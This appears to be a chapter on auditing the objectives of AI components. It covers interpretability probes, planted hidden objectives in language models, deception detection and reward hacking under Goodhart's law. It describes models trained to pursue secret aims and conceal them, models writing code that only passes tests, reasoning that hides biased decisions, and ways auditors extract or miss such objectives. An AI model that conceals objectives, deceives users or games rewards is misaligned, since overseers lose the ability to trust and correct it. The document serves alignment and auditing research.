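A linear probe is a linear formula fitted to predict a quantity, such as the price, from the component's activations. If the formula also predicts the price in hours that the auditor held back from the fitting, the activations contain the price. A probe with extra layers can detect information stored in a more complicated form, but it may also compute the answer itself. For example, such a probe for the temperature at which heating stops might calculate that temperature from the price.

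A probe can find only what the auditor thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no such choice in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, called *features*, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*_K*d*_K

Almost all the strengths *z* are zero for any given token. The auditor reads the passages where a feature is strongest and guesses what it represents.

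Other tools turn activations into words directly. The *logit lens* applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer, which shows the words the model would produce if it stopped there. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its answers are easy to read but, like any language model's, can be wrong.

These tools may miss an objective that has no representation of its own. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without having any internal feature for them, since each one comes out of the search. They don't find this exact mechanism very plausible in language models, but the example shows that a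 regular pattern of behaviour need not have a single internal cause.

### Showing that the information affects behaviour

Finding the price inside the heating network would prove little, because the price is an input and the network could carry it through every layer without using it. To test whether the network uses the price, the auditor leaves the input at €0.30 and changes the activations so that the probe reads €0.40. If the network has learned the trade-off in the cost formula, it will stop heating at 19.0 °C instead of 19.5 °C. If it still stops at 19.5 °C, either the network doesn't use the price or the auditor has changed a copy that the network doesn't use.

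*Steering* is an intervention of this kind. The auditor adds a chosen direction *v* to the activations:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. Researchers often obtain *v* by subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set, such as honest and dishonest answers. In *activation patching*, the auditor instead copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

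Strong steering can also produce behaviour that the model would never show otherwise. Sheshadri and colleagues found in their AuditBench study that models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have. Auditors therefore need comparison cases to check that steering changes the behaviour in question and little else.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes and patching. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in each of 300 grids with walls, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

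About 97% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. A model that tended to move down and to the right, for example, would have done worse on some of these versions.

Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Fewer than 3% of its moves in this layout were non-optimal, but three quarters of those went towards the key. In another layout, one of two equally short routes to the goal passed over a useless key, and the model picked it up in 67% of runs.

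Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association. The prompt also explained what keys and doors do, which may have implied that the key mattered. Either way, an auditor who tested only grids without keys would have missed the model's attraction to them.

The probes tested for an internal map of the grid in the model's activations. Each probe received the activations and a pair of coordinates, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer got 76% of squares right and a linear probe only 39%. The hidden-layer probe tended to mark several squares around the goal, but even on the largest grids its best guess was on average less than two squares from the goal.

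A model with a blurred map might make mistakes that are sensible on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a poor map rather than a missing goal. Some of this agreement must be chance, because two of the four moves often shorten the route on an open grid. The model's moves also matched the real grid slightly better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), so the probe probably didn't recover all the information the model used.

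Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from just before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5% of the time using activations from just after. Guessing would give 25%. Longer plans were easier to decode from the pre-reasoning activations, which let the probe get the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing.

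Accuracy in reading the map also fell after the reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. An auditor looking for a goal may therefore learn more from activations recorded before the model reasons than from those recorded just before it acts.

The patching results were weaker. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's move only when they replaced every layer at once, at either the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens comes close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about how the model represents its goal. Patching single layers at the tokens where the probes had read the map had no effect, and nobody has yet shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

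### How Marks and colleagues planted an objective

In the maze experiment, the researchers put the goal in the prompt, whereas Marks and colleagues trained an objective into their model and then trained the model to hide it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the three stages of this training and repeat them, with some changes, on Llama 3.3 70B.

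Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit these biases without revealing why, and finally to resist questions designed to extract a confession. Concealment was part of the objective, because one of the biases was a very low score for any answer saying that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

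Both projects left five biases out of the second stage. In the replica, that stage made the model exploit those five more often too, which is some evidence that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a set of separate habits. However, the documents had described all the biases, so the model already had the information it needed to exploit them.

The three human teams that found the objective all had access to the model's internals and training data, and they traced the behaviour to the documents from the first stage. The team with only black-box access failed, but some black-box methods can get around a model's training to conceal its objective. Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model biases. The figure rose to 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person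 description of an assistant behaving oddly. Neither method worked on the replica once it had been through the last stage.

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside the replica with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the original Llama model. They listed the 20 features most active at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. One of these features was active both on the documents that described the biases and where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or urging the user to vote.

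In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, with some activity on text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on that description might have dismissed it as a feature for technical writing. The researchers already knew the planted objective when they began looking, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it.

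Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an attempt to automate the same audit. An agent with chat, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to success. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, so it may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

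### Tools compared on 56 models

Results from one planted objective are too narrow a basis for choosing tools. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including agreeing with users who are wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with 40,000 synthetic documents or with 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They also used two methods to train models not to confess, which made four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in all.

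The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After questioning a target, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them right. The agent had 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing text outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
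| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the investigator began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts for the target and returned all the replies. This made a large difference, although the underlying tools were the same.

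Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a developer given ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would have a lot of checking to do. Every target also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would flag a harmless model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. But two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

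White-box tools helped in AuditBench only on the easiest targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker method of preventing confessions, but left it at about 34% on the corresponding models trained with conversations. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered the rate by 3.5 points when the training used documents and by 3.8 points when it used conversations.

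The training method also explains much of the best tool's success. The tool has a model continue plain text, which resembles how the researchers trained some of the models on documents. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained that way, but its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the remaining models. On models trained with conversations and the stronger method of preventing confessions, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than ordinary chat.

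### Why a useful tool may not help an investigator

Some of the tools found relevant evidence without improving the investigation, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Often the agent didn't use its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue plain text, it never did. When it could choose the opening words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway.

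Other tools distracted the agent. In runs where it read summaries from Petri, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to check possible problems that Petri had flagged. It also missed behaviours that it would normally have found. Steering the target towards honesty produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

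The agents did not always reach the right hypothesis, even with good evidence. One model wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, by contrast, features related to AI governance led the agents to ask about specific laws, and the number of successful runs rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Agents succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two tools that used a helper model.

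Interpretability looked less useful in AuditBench than in Anthropic's experiment with the earlier game. The sparse autoencoder in the earlier experiment was better suited to its target, because Marks and colleagues had trained it on the target model's own activations and on the planted documents, while the AuditBench tool used one trained on the original Llama model. A more capable investigator might also make better use of the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Tests of a tool in isolation are still a poor guide to its value in an audit.

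### Comparing a model with its peers

An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives the auditor thousands of features without showing which are unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose removing whatever a model shares with a group of other models and examining the rest.

They run four reference models on the same text and learn one shared list of feature strengths *z* from all their activations. For a new model, the auditor fits only a *decoder D*, a table of weights that reconstructs the new model's activations *h* from the shared features as closely as possible. The part left over is the *residual*:

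*r* = *h* − *Dz*

A second sparse autoencoder then searches the residual for features. Wu and Che tested this on Mistral and Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. They planted three objectives in each model: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. Suppressing the six highest-ranked directions cut the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to zero and did not affect the comparison answers.

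Wu and Che had a large advantage over a real auditor. They trained the second autoencoder on answers to prompts that brought out the planted objective, and ranked features by how much more active they were on those answers than on ordinary ones. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have no such prompts. On Mistral, the only model where Wu and Che ran the full comparison, two existing methods ranked a relevant feature 9th and 12th, so an auditor willing to read a dozen feature descriptions would have found one with any of the three methods. Suppression could also make the answers generic, so part of the drop to zero may reflect vaguer writing.

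The method also misses anything the reference models share, so if all four had learned to flatter users, it would not detect flattery. By contrast, the residual for an unmodified Qwen model contained features about emergency powers and public order. Suppressing them reduced law-and-order framing in the model's answers on social issues from 100% to 42%. Wu and Che caution that a different reference group might have shared this framing, and it would then not have stood out.

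### Training a model to report its own objective

If a model can describe its objective, the auditor could try to make it more willing to do so. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted the mistake when the user asked whether the answer was true.

They tested the model on long tasks where its instructions contained a secret objective and told it to keep that objective confidential. In one task, the user wanted flights for a group of visitors, and the model had secret instructions to book only American Airlines even though it was far more expensive. Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with

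F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of confessions that were true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted. The original model never confessed and scored 0, while the retrained model scored 0.98. Under further questioning, the retrained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original revealed none.

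The model had to produce the wrong answers itself during training. When Li and colleagues trained it only to admit mistakes that they had written into the conversation, most of the effect disappeared. The admissions also had to match what the model treated as true. On hard questions that it consistently got wrong, training it to call its usual answer false had little effect on its honesty elsewhere.

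The training also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. It did so 61% of the time, down from 72%. Since the secret was itself an instruction, some of the confessions may come from this change, although Li and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause. A more serious problem for an auditor is that the model could read the objectives in its prompt. A model that acquired an objective through training might be unable to describe it, even if it was honest.

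### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A passage that states an intention to mislead the user is unusually clear evidence of deception, and Smith and colleagues consider such passages a sound basis for identifying deception in the models of 2025. The most sophisticated examples of deception known then all relied on written reasoning.

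The absence of a written deceptive plan is much weaker evidence, because the written reasoning does not always reflect what determined the answer. If researchers label a model deceptive only when it writes down such a plan, they will count every case of unwritten deception as honest and may build detectors that recognise only written deception. Smith and colleagues also expect the problem to grow, because models can do more and more computation without writing anything, and future ones might encode their reasoning or carry it out entirely in activations.

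Training can also remove the evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. In training, the model earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities but lost them if a summary mentioned nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, so a reader checking the summaries for mentions of nationality would find none. The same could happen to a model's written reasoning if developers penalise what it contains, so an auditor should ask whether they have.

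### Whether planted objectives resemble natural ones

Almost all the evidence about these tools comes from objectives that researchers planted, because otherwise no one knows the right answer. Researchers usually plant an objective by training the model briefly on a narrow topic. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's representations. An objective that emerged gradually over long training might be more spread out and harder to find.

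Some planted behaviours are hardly objectives. One AuditBench model grows more cheerful as a conversation goes on, which need not serve a further purpose. Smith and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does without necessarily giving it a belief or an aim. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a reflex rather than a wish to mislead her. Training on documents is meant to instil beliefs, but researchers still have to test whether the model holds them, and training the model to conceal those beliefs makes testing harder.

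One proposed remedy is to have the test model acquire its misalignment in roughly the way a real model might. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that the two models' internal representations should then roughly match too. For example, researchers can let a model learn to cheat on its training tasks and see whether wider misbehaviour follows. This makes the test more realistic, but the researchers no longer choose the objective, so they don't know for certain what the auditors should find.

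### Why goals are hard to attribute to language models

Smith and colleagues, much like Dennett, treat a system as having a belief or a goal to the extent that this helps to predict its behaviour. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so someone who knows two of the three can often infer the other. If a dog goes to the kitchen, we can infer that it probably believes there is food there, because we can safely assume that dogs want food. Nobody knows which desires, if any, to assume for a language model, and its beliefs are uncertain too. An auditor who sees only the model's actions must therefore infer both at once. Armstrong and Mindermann described this difficulty for irrational agents.

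A language model's beliefs also depend heavily on its prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, and they think the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. Another prompt cast Gemini as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the president asked about a security breach that nobody else knew of. Gemini replied with a false assurance and described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. It had probably treated the prompt as a request for fiction, in which case the false statement is weak evidence of whether it would deceive a real user.

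The same question applies to AuditBench, which trained each model to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and reminded it of that identity in every audit. The hidden behaviour might belong to that character and disappear when the model plays another. An auditor can test this by changing the prompt, but the result can be ambiguous because the new prompt may also change the model's beliefs or start a new role.

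In ordinary conversation, a language model acts only through words, so if it contradicts itself, the auditor has no independent way to decide which statement to believe. Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents that also take actions such as editing code. If an agent tells a user that it looked for the best fares and then books every seat on the same expensive airline, its bookings are better evidence of its objective than its claim.

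## Measuring the gap between the proxy and the intended outcome

The objective a component pursues is usually a proxy for the intended outcome. An auditor who has identified that objective still has to find out what happens to the intended outcome as the component gets better at improving the proxy. This depends on the *proxy gap*, the difference between how the proxy and the intended outcome rank the same behaviours. The gap does no harm until the component can choose between behaviours that the two rank differently.

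### A fan heater beside the sensor

In the heating controller, the sensor reading has always matched the room temperature, so the two would be perfectly correlated in a winter's log. Then someone puts a small fan heater under the sensor and connects it to the controller. Each kWh the fan heater uses warms the sensor by 5 °C but the room by only 0.5 °C. The main heater still warms both by 1 °C per kWh.

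The room starts at 19 °C, 2 °C below target. A euro spent on the fan heater now moves the sensor reading five times as far as a euro spent on the main heater, so the controller uses only the fan heater. It minimises

cost(*e*) = 0.30 × *e* + 0.10 × (19 + 5*e* − 21)²

which is lowest at *e* = 0.34 kWh.

| | Main heater only | With the fan heater |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used | 0.5 kWh | 0.34 kWh |
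| Sensor | 19.5 °C | 20.7 °C |
| Room | 19.5 °C | 19.17 °C |
| Room's shortfall from 21 °C | 1.5 °C | 1.83 °C |
| Cost in the formula | €0.375 | €0.111 |
| Cost using the room's temperature | €0.375 | €0.437 |

The controller's best achievable cost falls by 70%, while the room gets colder. The last row uses the room's temperature in the formula instead of the sensor's. By that measure, the household would do better with the heating off, which would cost €0.40.

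Nothing in the log indicated this, because a correlation describes only the behaviour it was measured on. An optimiser searches for behaviour that scores better than anything in the log, and the fan heater made such behaviour possible.

### What a correlation guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

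They tested the definition in three simulators and on a language model. For the language model, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. In all four settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table gives the true reward. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Setting | Base policy | Optimised for the proxy | Best result with a penalty for straying from the base policy |
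|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The last column shows that a flawed proxy can still be useful if the optimiser stays close to familiar behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version of this. If *r* is the correlation under the base policy, and gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

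true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the old one's. If the new policy does only an evenly chosen half of what the old one did, χ² is 1, and if it does only a fifth, χ² is 4. With *r* = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement.

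The theorem requires that the new policy only do things the old one also did. In the heating log, *r* is 1, which would make the guarantee perfect, but the theorem doesn't apply because the new policy runs a fan heater and the old controller never did.

An auditor should compare the situations that two policies lead to, as well as their individual actions. In the insulin simulator, one policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, yet it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

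### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A popular version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish behind the law.

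*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, for instance because it contains noise. Suppose an engineer tests 50 heaters once each and buys the one with the highest efficiency reading. That heater is probably good, but it was probably also lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected true value *X* when the reading is *X* plus independent noise *Z* and both are normally distributed:

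E[*X* | reading] = E[*X*] + (reading − E[*X*] − E[*Z*]) × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

If the heaters vary as much as the test errors do, and the errors average zero, a heater that reads 10 points above average is on average only 5 points above it. The engineer's chosen heater is therefore likely to be worse than its reading suggests, but it is still the best choice, because a higher reading always implies a better heater on average. If the outcome gets worse as the proxy improves, an auditor should suspect a cause other than this simple noise.

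*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. In a reward model's training examples, longer answers might always be better. A language model optimised against that reward model may then write answers far longer than any of those examples, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Gao and colleagues have seen trained models produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolating beyond the data, and describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply.

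*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. The fan heater is mostly an example of this. The sensor reading rises when the room is warm, but raising the reading directly doesn't warm the room.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when somebody manipulates the measure. If a landlord sends extra heat to whichever flat has the coldest sensor, a tenant can put an ice pack on their sensor.

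The distinction helps an auditor recommend a remedy. The engineer can allow for noise by shrinking each reading towards the average, and the household can move the sensor away from the fan heater. Neither remedy would stop the tenant from cooling the sensor with an ice pack.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

An auditor might hope to certify that a proxy is safe however hard a component optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show why this is rarely possible. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

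*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′)

where *J* is the expected total reward. In words, moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

The paper illustrates the definition with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Each list below gives the reward for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | A pair that the proxy ranks wrongly |
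|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | – |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | – |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

Leaving out a room or ignoring differences between rooms is sometimes harmless, but a small change in the numbers can make it harmful.

Even the harmless cases depend on the robot having just eight options. Suppose it can also choose among them at random, and the proxy ignores the kitchen, as in the top row. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.1, and otherwise doing nothing, scores 0.1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen for certain scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy is therefore hackable, because it ranks a robot that usually does nothing above one that always cleans the kitchen.

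Skalse and colleagues prove that if a component can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. But if the list of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that departs from the true reward's ranking, whether by simplifying it or in some other way.

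Skalse and colleagues accept that the definition may be too strict. It counts behaviour that scores low on the proxy but has an excellent true result, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked in practice. Since almost every proxy is hackable in this sense, an auditor learns more by asking which misranked behaviours the component can reach. The controller could not reach any with the main heater alone, but it could once someone connected the fan.

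### Leaving out something people value

Many proxies leave out part of what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, where the objective includes only some of the attributes people value. An example would be a ranking that optimises engagement and ignores users' well-being.

If optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy provably ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above that value, the optimiser could lower it a little further to raise one that the proxy includes.

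This need not make people worse off overall, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for a condition under which it must. They consider the set of states that resources allow and whose true value is at least *u*, ignoring any lower limits on the attributes. Their condition, *compactness*, is that this set is closed and bounded for every *u*. Roughly, this means that pushing an attribute up or down indefinitely will either exhaust the resources or take the true value below *u*. Optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the true value below any given level if and only if this condition holds, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

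The philosopher Sven Neth objects to this condition in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In his example, people value happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. An optimiser told to maximise happiness alone ends at about *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, but a small gain if it began with 2 of each. The condition holds in both cases, but the lower limit of zero on beauty can prevent a loss that the theorem would otherwise predict.

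Neth also finds the condition too demanding, because it excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level. Proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. If it holds, optimising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they are now, but the result doesn't establish when the harm will begin.

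An auditor can turn Neth's condition into questions for the household. Suppose the controller could also close the ventilation to keep heat in. The cost formula omits fresh air, and the household would presumably think a house with no fresh air was worse than the present one, however warm and cheap it was. The auditor should then recommend a minimum rate of ventilation.

### Distances between reward functions

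When the auditor has two written reward functions, such as a simple formula and a more detailed one, they can calculate how far apart the two are. *EPIC*, which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, first removes differences in scale, since these don't affect behaviour. It also removes certain shaping rewards that can't affect which policy is best. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two functions over a chosen spread of situations, and calculates

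distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent and 1 if they are opposite. A small distance between the proxy and the true reward limits how much true reward people can lose when a component follows the best policy for the proxy.

The cleaning robot shows how this distance differs from hackability. Only scale has to be removed, so the formula applies directly to the total rewards for the robot's eight options, each counted once. The proxy that treats all rooms alike is 0.22 from a true reward of 1, 1.5 and 3 for the three rooms. It is hackable, but a robot that fully optimises it cleans every room and loses no true reward. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is further from its true reward, at 0.30, but is unhackable among those options. A robot that fully optimises it may leave the kitchen dirty and lose a third of the true reward.

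*STARC*, a later family of distances from a group that included Joar Skalse and Gleave, can account for how actions change the environment. It also gives bounds in both directions: if the distance is small, no change in policy that raises the proxy reward can lose much true reward, and if the distance is large, some such change loses a lot.

The EPIC distance depends on which situations the auditor includes. If they include only choices about the main heater, the distance between the sensor-based formula and the room-based one is zero. Computing the distance also requires a written version of the true objective, which auditors rarely have. They can more often measure the outcome directly.

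### Raising the pressure in steps

A direct measurement shows how the outcome responds as the component optimises harder. The auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a measure of the intended outcome that the component can improve only by improving the outcome itself.
2. Record the proxy and the outcome under ordinary behaviour.
3. Increase the optimisation pressure in steps, and record both again at each step.
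4. Plot both against the pressure, and look for the point where the outcome stops improving.

For the heating controller, the independent measure could be a thermometer in the middle of the room and the electricity bill. A second sensor beside the first would be useless, because the fan heater would warm both. The auditor can increase the optimisation pressure by letting the controller use more and more energy from the fan heater, again starting from 19 °C.

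| What the controller may use | Cost in the formula | Room's shortfall | Cost using the room's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0.400 | 2.00 °C | €0.400 |
| Main heater | €0.375 | 1.50 °C | €0.375 |
| Main heater and up to 0.05 kWh from the fan | €0.315 | 1.73 °C | €0.388 |
| Main heater and up to 0.10 kWh from the fan | €0.255 | 1.95 °C | €0.410 |
| Main heater and up to 0.20 kWh from the fan | €0.160 | 1.90 °C | €0.421 |
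| Main heater and unlimited fan | €0.111 | 1.83 °C | €0.437 |

Both costs fall at first, so an auditor who stopped at the second row would conclude that the proxy was working. After that, the formula's cost keeps falling while the other cost rises. The shortfall alone is misleading because it shrinks again beyond 0.10 kWh. The total still gets worse, because the extra electricity does so little for the room.

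For trained components, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) increases optimisation pressure by using larger models, training for longer, allowing finer control over actions or supplying more accurate observations. With a language model, an auditor can use *best-of-n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. A larger *n* means more pressure.

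### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues used best-of-*n* to produce some of the best-known curves of this kind. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold score as well.

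They measured pressure by the *KL divergence*, which indicates how far optimisation has moved the answers away from what the model originally produced. For best-of-*n* it has an exact formula:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives 6.91 − 1.00 ≈ 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. With *d* as the square root of KL, the gold score closely followed

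*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises, peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and returns to its starting level at twice that value of *d*. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score would peak at *d* = 2, where KL is 4 and *n* is about 148. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers would give a higher proxy score than the best of 148, but a slightly lower gold score.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data delayed or reduced the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

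KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement, so an auditor comparing the two should plot the outcome against the proxy score instead.

Gao and colleagues also tried penalising KL during reinforcement learning, and found that this raised the gold score no more than stopping early did. Laidlaw and colleagues used such a penalty and got a better result than their base policy, 16.81 against 16.37. The two findings are compatible, because stopping early can also beat the starting point.

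The curves show how a proxy fails when measured against another reward model, so they omit any difference between what people reward and what they want. If human judges prefer answers that merely look right, the gold score would also be higher for those answers.

### Sudden failures

Pan and colleagues found less predictable failures. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings and trained systems of increasing size on each. For five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the systems grew. In four of those cases, three in simulated traffic and one in a simulated epidemic, it fell abruptly once the system passed a certain size.

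In one traffic simulation, the true objective was mainly to keep journeys short, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge self-driving cars onto a motorway while slightly slowing the cars already there. Larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether. The many cars on the motorway then moved faster, which raised the average speed even though the cars on the slip road were not moving.

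In the epidemic example, the proxy included health and economic harms but not political ones. A larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before there were many signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but such a policy could cause public unrest.

The fifth failure was in a blood glucose simulator, where the proxy measured only the patient's health and left out the cost of treatment. The true reward declined gradually. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar simulator with a proxy that had roughly the opposite fault. It prioritised saving money on insulin, and the simulated patients' health deteriorated badly.

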